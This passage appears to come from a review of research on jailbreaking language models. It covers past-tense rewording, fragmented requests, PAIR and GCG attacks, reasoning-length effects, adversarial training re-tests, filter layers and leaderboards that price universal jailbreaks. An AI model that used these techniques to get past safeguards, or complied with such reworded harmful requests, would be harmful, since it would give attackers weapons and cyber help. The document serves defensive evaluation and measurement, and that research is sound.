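| GPT-4o, past tense | 88 | 65 | 73 |

The reasoning models did better than GPT-4o according to both model judges, but the attack still succeeded on at least half of the requests. The low rates for plain requests are also weak evidence of how well the models themselves refuse, because OpenAI ran a separate filter that blocked an average of 78% of plain requests and 27% of past-tense requests. Without the filter, more of both would probably have succeeded.

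Users see only a summary of o1's reasoning, but these summaries suggest why the attack worked. In successful attacks, they typically showed the model noting that the request might be harmful, then treating it as a question about history and answering. The model had evidently interpreted the request correctly, but failed because the past tense gave it a reason to treat answering as acceptable. Reasoning can therefore make a model less sensitive to spelling and encoding while leaving it sensitive to any wording that bears on the user's purpose.

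A model can also work out a harmful aim and still help with it. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) gave models harmful requests either in full or as fragments they had to combine. On average, the models responded safely to 100% of the full requests but to 52% to 60% of the fragmented ones, depending on the kind of inference needed. Placing the full requests in a very long text lowered the safe rate only to 95%, so length alone doesn't explain the failures.

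### What should count as a success?

The success rate against o1-mini falls from 84% to 50% when Llama-3 70B replaces GPT-4 as the judge, and even 50% may be too high. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that many of the answers counted as successes did not meet OpenAI's definition of a jailbreak. Some gave general advice on writing an article instead of the requested article, and some left out the details of a recipe. The attack success rate fell little, but the answers became less useful to an attacker.

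A single count of failures can include very different answers, as two examples from a joint exercise between OpenAI and Anthropic show (OpenAI, 2025). Asked how people had promoted racism in the past, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 listed segregation, discriminatory laws and propaganda, much as a history textbook would. Asked how restaurant owners had deceived health inspectors in the past, OpenAI's o4-mini explained in detail how to forge the records. OpenAI presents both as failures, but only the second gives much practical help with the original request.

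The automatic grader in that exercise also made many mistakes, typically when a model redirected the user instead of refusing bluntly. Safe-completion training encourages such answers, so a grader that looks for refusal phrases would make these models look less safe than they are. Testers should instead check whether the answer provides the harmful help originally requested.

They should also report how serious the failures are. Yuan and colleagues graded unsafe answers by the severity and likelihood of the harm they could cause. On requests related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk, compared with 42.7% of o3's. These percentages cover only unsafe answers, so they have to be read alongside how often each model gives unsafe answers.

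### Does longer reasoning make refusals more robust?

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied how long o1-mini and o1-preview reasoned before answering. Longer reasoning helped most when the right answer was unambiguous. For example, when attackers inserted text into an arithmetic problem to make the model answer wrongly, their success rate usually fell towards zero as reasoning increased. On 60 harmful requests, each tried with 35 known jailbreaks, the models' goodness@0.1 also rose almost steadily with longer reasoning.

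More reasoning did not clearly help against changes of wording. In one test, the researchers filled the prompt with examples of compliance and then made a harmful request. The attack succeeded less than 5% of the time with plain requests but up to 25% of the time with past-tense ones, and longer reasoning gave no clear protection. In another test, a second model rephrased each request up to 25 times, using the results of earlier failures. It consistently succeeded within a few attempts, however long the defending model reasoned.

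Zaremba and colleagues attribute these results to ambiguity. The attacking model often began by removing any sign of harmful intent from the request. Answering the new request may not have broken OpenAI's rules, even though the judge counted the answer as help with the original one. This explanation is plausible and fits the less specific answers in the past-tense study. It also means more thinking time alone can't solve the problem, because the policy has to specify what the model may say when intent is unclear.

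Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview without knowing how much reasoning it was doing. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning levels, between 15.6 and 16.8 at the middle three, and 22.6 at the highest. Each average is based on only 20 successful prompts. When the researchers tried the successful prompts at other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

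An attacker may also be able to shorten the reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that did this to o1-mini and so made it easier to manipulate, although o1-preview resisted the prompt much better. Developers can monitor for this attack because an unusually short chain of thought is easy to detect.

Open models show a similar split between clear instructions and harmful requests. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested 12 reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They set a budget of between 100 and 16,000 tokens for the chain of thought, cutting it off at the limit or prompting the model to continue if it stopped early. When the prompt told QwQ-32B to ignore instructions hidden in a document, the share it ignored rose from about 35% to about 75% as the budget grew. Refusal rates on the plain harmful requests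 in SORRY-Bench barely changed, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70% at every budget.

Long reasoning creates a further risk when users can read it. When Wu and colleagues judged the chain of thought instead of the final answer, safety on SORRY-Bench fell by 20 to 40 percentage points as the reasoning budget grew. They point out that every extra token is another chance for harmful text to appear. If each token had a 0.01% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful token would be about 10% in 1,000 tokens and 80% in 16,000. This calculation exaggerates the practical danger, because one harmful token is rarely useful to an attacker. Still, safety tests of open models, and of services that display their reasoning, need to cover the reasoning as well as the final answer.

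*D-REX* (2025) found that models with longer chains of thought were easier to jailbreak, but it found no consistent trend when comparing chains of similar length. The link between longer chains and easier jailbreaks probably reflects other differences between the models.

### Does the reasoning decide the outcome?

Longer reasoning would make little difference if the model had effectively settled on its answer before it began reasoning. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested this in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, using four open models, 2,500 harmful requests and 2,885 harmless ones. They sampled 32 answers to each request with reasoning on and 32 with it off, and recorded whether the model refused more than half the time in each setting. The result was the same in both settings for 70% to 97% of requests, depending on the model and the type of request.

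Ri and colleagues found that reasoning made no model better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. It made Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning more compliant in general, and GPT-OSS-20B more likely to refuse. They also examined several methods meant to improve safety reasoning, some of which retrain the model, but these mostly increased over-refusal.

Whether the model would refuse was often predictable from the start of its chain of thought. A simple classifier using the activations at the first token predicted refusal with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%, where chance is 50%. When the researchers kept only the first fifth of a chain of thought and sampled eight final answers from that point, the eight usually agreed. The text often appeared to alternate between complying and refusing, but about 74% of these apparent reversals came when the outcome was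 already almost certain. Ordinary refusals are shallow in a similar way.

As Ri and colleagues acknowledge, it isn't a fault that an outcome can be predicted early when a request is plainly harmful or plainly harmless. They also made their comparison by switching off reasoning in models that had been trained to reason, so it can't show what the training contributed. A model could learn a policy through written reasoning and later apply it without writing anything out. Some evidence suggests that refusal works differently in reasoning models. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that removing the refusal direction was a less reliable way to make these models comply than it is for ordinary chat models, and that it also damaged the reasoning models' other abilities.

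### Reasoning and plain refusals under the same changes

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) made one of the most direct comparisons on an open model in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*. They first trained the base version of Llama-3.1 8B on plain refusals, using up to 5,000 harmful requests and 30,000 ordinary ones. The model refused plain harmful requests well but did poorly on past-tense requests, persuasive rewordings, a cipher and human-written jailbreaks, none of which were in its training data. Its activations on these attacks overlapped with those on harmless requests.

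The researchers then trained the model to reason before refusing. As in deliberative alignment, another model wrote the examples using guidelines that were removed before training. These guidelines described how to reason, such as by considering several possibilities and scoring one's own progress for safety, rather than setting a policy for each kind of harm. The trained model resisted the unfamiliar attacks significantly better than the one trained on plain refusals. In early trials, however, models sometimes gave their reasoning a suitable safety score and then failed to refuse, so the researchers had to add a guideline that tied the final answer to the score.

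Wang, Qin and colleagues argue that plain refusal training leaves a model with knowledge it fails to use. When they sampled 128 answers to each attack and counted an attack as successful only if no answer was safe, the attack success rate fell by an average of 60%. This drop is weaker support than it appears, because a model that refuses only 2% of the time has a 92% chance of refusing at least once in 128 attempts. The direct comparison between the two kinds of training is better evidence.

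*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) gave open reasoning models a small amount of safety-reasoning training on plain harmful requests. After training, past-tense requests, adaptive attacks and attacks that supply the opening of the response succeeded much less often, but their success rates remained high. Protection was weaker against the varied jailbreaks in WildJailbreak. The paper compared the trained models with the same kind of model without this training, so training on plain refusals might have produced some of the same improvement.

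In its exercise with Anthropic, OpenAI tested reasoning and non-reasoning models on the same 60 harmful requests, each changed in about 20 ways. Rewriting the requests in the past tense worked much more consistently against GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 than against o3. But it was also the most effective change against Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which were reasoning too, so reasoning alone was not enough to stop the attack. OpenAI may have trained o3 on examples of it, since researchers had published the attack a year earlier.

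Reasoning training can also leave much of a model's earlier behaviour in place. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) reproduced deliberative alignment by training six open chat models (the students) on reasoning written by seven open reasoning models (the teachers). Larger teachers gave safer answers, but learning from a larger teacher did not reliably make a student safer. The researchers also sampled eight answers to each harmful request. For many of the requests that a model had failed on a single attempt, more than half of the eight answers were safe.

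The unsafe answers also had activations closer to those of the same model before safety training, which suggests that the old behaviour remained alongside the new reasoning. Pathmanathan and Huang used this to choose, from each set of eight answers, the one least like the original model's. Compared with taking a single answer, this reduced the attack success rate by 28% on the DAN jailbreaks, 31% on WildJailbreak and 35% on StrongREJECT. It also lowered scores by about 8% on maths problems and 11% on general knowledge, and required generating eight answers for each one a user received.

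## What independent re-tests and deployed models show

Most of the results so far come from researchers testing their own methods. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* re-tested the released models from distributional adversarial training (DAT), which trains on requests written by a diffusion model, and found them easier to break than the original paper had reported. At least one attack succeeded on 44% of requests for Qwen2.5 14B, compared with 18% in the original paper, and on 47% for Llama-3 8B, compared with 36%.

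Both papers used the same 100 JailbreakBench requests, the same five kinds of attack and the same released models. The table gives percentages, first from *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, which introduced DAT, and then from the re-test. In the PAIR attack, a second language model keeps rewriting the request.

| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | Random changes | Plain | Diffusion | Best-of-all ASR | XSTest, answered | MMLU |
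|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, untrained | 92 → 91 | 45 → 92 | 98 → 99 | 27 → 29 | 99 → 98 | 100 → 100 | 74.8 → 84.0 | 78.9 → 78.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, DAT | 5 → 6 | 0 → 35 | 2 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 14 → 11 | 18 → 44 | 46.4 → 50.0 | 77.3 → 77.3 |
| Llama-3 8B, untrained | 39 → 59 | 30 → 70 | 99 → 100 | 33 → 37 | 98 → 99 | 100 → 100 | 66.0 → 80.0 | 63.8 → 63.8 |
| Llama-3 8B, DAT | 8 → 2 | 8 → 38 | 0 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 32 → 15 | 36 → 47 | 46.4 → 42.4 | 63.9 → 63.1 |
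| Llama-3 8B, latent | 9 → 11 | 15 → 56 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 4 | 94 → 92 | 94 → 96 | 44.4 → 52.8 | 61.9 → 61.9 |
| Llama-3 8B, circuit breakers | 3 → 0 | 9 → 48 | 56 → 59 | 13 → 14 | 92 → 92 | 94 → 98 | 67.2 → 79.2 | 63.6 → 63.6 |

### Where the two tests differ

On Qwen, PAIR accounts for the whole difference between the two tests. It never succeeded against the DAT model in the original test, so the 18% must come entirely from the other four attacks. In the re-test, those four succeeded on a similar share, between 11% and 19%.

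On Llama, the 11-point rise reflects two larger, opposing changes. PAIR's success rate rose by 30 points, but the other four attacks together broke 15% to 17% of the requests, compared with 32% to 36% in the original test. Most of that fall came from the diffusion attack, whose success rate halved.

### Possible causes of the difference

The number of attempts is unlikely to explain the re-test's higher rates, because both papers allowed PAIR 20 attempts per request. If all requests were equally easy to break, the re-test would have needed to run the whole attack three to seven times per request to raise the original rates to the ones it found. Requests vary in difficulty, so it would have needed even more runs.

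The choice of judge is also unlikely to be the main cause. Both papers counted an answer as harmful if its StrongREJECT score was above 0.5, but StrongREJECT has two versions, a set of instructions for a general model and a specially trained classifier. The re-test used the classifier, while the DAT paper doesn't specify which version scored the attacks. A judge that labeled answers harmful more readily should also have raised the rates for plain requests, because both papers sampled each request 1,000 times and false alarms add up over that many attempts. Yet no model's rate on plain requests changed by more than four points.

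The Qwen model is almost certainly the same in both papers, because its scores on MMLU and two tests of school science match to the last reported digit. The Llama model may not be the same, because its MMLU scores differ by 0.8 points, while those of the other five models match exactly. It is also the only model that answered fewer XSTest requests in the re-test, and the diffusion attack and GCG both worked less well against it.

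The released Llama model may be a slightly more cautious version than the one in the DAT paper's main results, which would explain all of this. The paper trained several Llama models with different settings, and one had a diffusion success rate of 22% and answered about 40% of XSTest. The evidence is only suggestive, because the two papers' scores for the untrained Qwen model on the harder science test also differ by 1.5 points.

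The PAIR results most likely differ because the two papers implemented the attack differently. PAIR's success rate rose by 30 to 47 points on all six models, including the two with no extra training, so the cause can't be specific to DAT. The DAT paper used Gemma 3 12B to write the attacks and a public toolbox to run them. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* used its own code and doesn't name the model that wrote its attacks. Running both versions of the code with the same attacking model would show which of these differences matters.

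Very small details can affect other attacks too. In the re-test, inserting one space between each request and its GCG suffix reduced the attack's success rate on the untrained Qwen model from 91% to 83%.

### Which of DAT's claims still hold

DAT still does better than latent adversarial training and circuit breakers in the re-test. On Llama, its best-of-all ASR was 47%, compared with 96% for latent adversarial training and 98% for circuit breakers. In the original paper, much of DAT's lead came from the diffusion attack, which resembles its training data. Without that attack, the re-test's figures would be 38% to 40% for DAT, at least 56% for latent adversarial training and at least 59% for circuit breakers. The stronger version of PAIR therefore makes DAT look less robust in absolute terms, but gives better evidence that it beats latent adversarial training.

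The re-test did not include MixAT or continuous training, DAT's closest competitors in the original paper. PAIR had succeeded on only 2% or 3% of requests to the MixAT models, and nobody knows how much more often the stronger version would succeed. The re-test is also not entirely neutral, since the researchers who ran it were proposing a rival method and had trained their own models on attacks from the same version of PAIR.

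The estimates of over-refusal also changed. The share of XSTest requests that Llama answered fell by 19.6 points with DAT in the original paper and by 37.6 points, or 94 of the 250 requests, in the re-test. Much of this change comes from Llama without DAT, which answered 66.0% of the requests in the original paper and 80.0% in the re-test, a difference of 35 requests. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* cut off answers at 256 tokens and had Qwen2.5 14B judge them, and differences in such choices can evidently produce a gap this large. Over-refusal figures from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even for the same model and requests.

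### Toolboxes for reproducible tests

The DAT paper uses the toolbox *AdversariaLLM* (Beyer, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2025) for its attacks. The toolbox provides standard versions of 12 attacks and datasets for measuring harmful answers and over-refusal. A companion package, JudgeZoo, contains 13 judges from earlier studies and warns users when their settings differ from those of the study they are reproducing.

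Beyer and colleagues found errors in older code that made attacks look weaker than they were. Some of the errors involved spaces and the markers that end a turn in a conversation, and a misplaced marker can make an attack fail even when the defence is weak. Correcting the errors raised GCG's success rate on Llama-2 7B by up to 28%, with the same model, requests and search method.

Another error had the opposite effect, because it counted attacks that nobody could carry out. GCG searches for a sequence of tokens, but a user can only send text, which the model's software then splits into tokens again. Neighbouring tokens can merge in this process, so the model may not receive the sequence that GCG found. Older code checked only the suffix and missed merges where the suffix meets the request. The toolbox checks the whole conversation. In 3,000 GCG runs, this wider check ruled out a further 2%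 of candidates and affected 94% of the runs.

Repeating a test exactly is difficult even when the model always picks the most probable token. Researchers usually process requests in batches to save time, which can change the answers. With a standard implementation, Llama 3.1 8B's 256-token answers to batched requests matched its answers to the same requests processed alone only 19% of the time. The toolbox raised this to 71%. Some models' chat formats also insert the current date, so a test can give different results on different days. The toolbox therefore stores every token sent to the model.

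It also records the queries, time and computation that each attack uses, and counts those used to find a prompt separately from those used to sample answers to it. This matters when comparing GCG, which uses most of its computation on the search, with random changes to the text, which need almost no search but a great many sampled answers.

Standard code makes results easier to compare, but it doesn't guarantee a strong attack. The DAT paper used the toolbox and got much lower PAIR success rates than the re-test did with its own code. The stronger attack is a better test of whether a defence is safe to rely on, provided the answers it obtains are really harmful. Attackers who adapt to a particular defence generally succeed much more often than its first tests suggest, as Schwinn and Geisler found with circuit breakers and Han and colleagues found with consistency training.

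Two tests can also share a name but measure different things. In the original HarmBench evaluation, Mazeika and colleagues applied 16 attack methods to the requests and trained their own judge. HELM Safety, a leaderboard from Stanford, sends the same requests without any attack and uses a different judge. A good HarmBench score from HELM therefore shows that a model refuses plain requests, but not whether it still refuses them when they are reworded.

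### Deployed models under attack

Like the research models, companies' current models refuse altered harmful requests less reliably than plain ones. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, several leading models earned ratings of "Good" or "Very Good" on the AILuminate safety benchmark in normal use, but safety fell for every model tested under jailbreak attempts. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found in *Security Stress Test* that the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused all of their direct harmful requests but complied with at least 98% of them under attack.

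The best closed models now do much better than this. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that one jailbreak attempt gets each of 54 models to help with chemical or biological weapons. In November 2026, the chance for chemical weapons was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Gray Swan keeps its test prompts private, so developers can't train on them.

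These rates apply to single attempts. If 50 attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 95% for Gemini and 51% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The true figures are probably lower because refusals are much harder to break for some requests than for others.

### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on 1 December that scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Artificial Analysis is a company that tests AI models. Its index has five parts:

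- FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA and OR-Bench-AA, which are based on public tests. OR-Bench consists of harmless requests that models are likely to refuse by mistake.
- AA-Safety-Adversarial, the company's own test of whether refusals hold when common jailbreak techniques are applied to the requests.

The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and the abuse of children. It leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy, where the right answer often depends on judgement or context. This makes the scores easier to interpret, but it also excludes many of the hardest cases for over-refusal.

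Each model's score combines its refusal rate on harmful requests with its compliance rate on harmless requests about the same kinds of harm, with more weight on refusals. Models that behave very differently can therefore get the same score. If the score were a weighted average with two thirds of the weight on refusals, a model that refused 99% of harmful requests and answered 60% of harmless ones would score 86, and so would a model with 86% on both. A company choosing a model for a hospital or a security team would want to see the two rates separately.

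Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services and runs open models on its own computers without safety filters. This reflects what a determined attacker could do, since anyone who downloads an open model can leave the filters out. But it also means a difference between an open and a closed model may come from the filters rather than the models. The launch article therefore discusses model refusals separately from blocks by the provider's interface.

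### Cost as a measure of robustness

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), FAR.AI, the nonprofit that ran the DeepSeek-V4-Pro test, instead estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. It defines this as a reusable attack that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into their basic parts, wrote software to recombine them, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models. The requests concerned chemical, biological and cyber attacks, among other threats.

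| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all subject areas, $24 for cyber attacks alone |

Attack success rates measure how many requests succeed within a fixed number of attempts. FAR.AI instead measures how much effort it takes to reach a fixed level of success. This is closer to what a developer needs to know, which is whether breaking the model takes more effort than most attackers will make. Most of that effort goes into finding the jailbreak, since the attacker can then reuse it on new requests with little extra work.

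The two measures can give conflicting results. If each of 100 jailbreaks worked on a different 1% of requests, an attacker who tried them all would succeed on every request. The attack success rate would be 100%, but none of the jailbreaks would be close to universal. The estimated cost could therefore be very high even if an attacker with one particular request in mind could easily break the model.

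The estimates assume an attacker who uses FAR.AI's software and puts in little effort of their own. For some models, an expert who learned from earlier attempts found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI also held some attacks back, and stresses that finding no universal jailbreak does not certify a model as secure. The article gives no figures for over-refusal, so it is unclear whether the two stronger models also refuse legitimate questions about chemistry, biology or computer security more often.

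### How filters affect the scores

None of these scores for closed models can be credited to training alone. Many providers run classifiers that check requests before they reach the model and answers before they reach the user. FAR.AI tested each company's safeguards as a whole, including refusal training, filters and monitors that read the model's reasoning. It attributes the strongest results to more than a year of investment in several layers of defence.

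For a service with filters on both requests and answers, the chance of a harmful answer reaching the user is

P(harm) = P(request passes) × P(model complies | request passes) × P(answer passes | model complies),

where the vertical bar means "given that". Suppose that 40% of harmful requests pass the first filter, the model complies with 25% of those, and 20% of the resulting answers pass the second filter. The overall rate is 0.40 × 0.25 × 0.20 = 2%. A service with no filters, whose model complies 2% of the time, would get the same score. Yet the first model is more than ten times as likely to comply with the requests that reach it.

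Filters can also change the apparent effect of rewording a request. The filter that Andriushchenko and Flammarion encountered on OpenAI's first reasoning models blocked far more plain requests than past-tense ones, so the filter's sensitivity to tense could explain some of the gap between the two forms. It is also unclear what has improved when a new version of a service resists an old jailbreak, because the developer may have retrained the model, retrained a filter or blocked the jailbreak's wording.

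Testers also disagree on how to count blocked requests. Scale Labs, which publishes AI leaderboards, gives a blocked harmful request the best possible score but does not count a blocked harmless request as a refusal. A provider that blocked everything would therefore get a perfect score on both kinds of request. The cloud company Ubicloud instead excludes blocked requests from the calculation and reports them separately.

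As a simplified example, suppose a provider blocks 60 of 100 harmful requests and 10 of 100 harmless ones. The model then gives harmful help with 20 of the remaining 40 harmful requests and refuses 9 of the remaining 90 harmless ones.

| Counting rule | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Scale Labs' rule | 20 of 100 (20%) | 9 of 100 (9%) |
| Leaving out blocked requests | 20 of 40 (50%) | 9 of 90 (10%) |
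| What users experience | 20 of 100 (20%) | 19 of 100 (19%) |

Leaving out blocked requests gives the closest estimate of the model's own behavior. But a filter is most likely to block the plainest harmful requests, which the model would probably have refused anyway. The remaining requests are harder than average, so the 50% may overstate how often the model would comply without a filter.

### Testing the model without its filters

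The direct solution is to switch the filters off and repeat the test. Outsiders can do this with open models, but with closed ones they need the developer to give them access. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give qualified outside evaluators adequate access to their models, including the versions with the fewest safety measures. The requirement doesn't apply to models already shown to be comparably safe to others, or when a company can't find suitable evaluators.

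Results from such tests would be most useful if developers published them beside results for the full service, using the same requests and number of attempts. Readers could then see how much of the protection comes from the model and how much from the filters. Including reworded requests would also show whether the filters and the model fail on the same wordings, which matters because several layers protect a service much less if one rewording gets past all of them.

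Even when a model is tested without filters, the result reflects everything the company did in training. To attribute a result to one method, researchers need to compare two models that differ only in that method. OpenAI made such a comparison for safe-completion training but did not test reworded requests. Companies rarely publish enough about their training for outsiders to build such a pair, so most of the controlled evidence about these methods comes from small open models.
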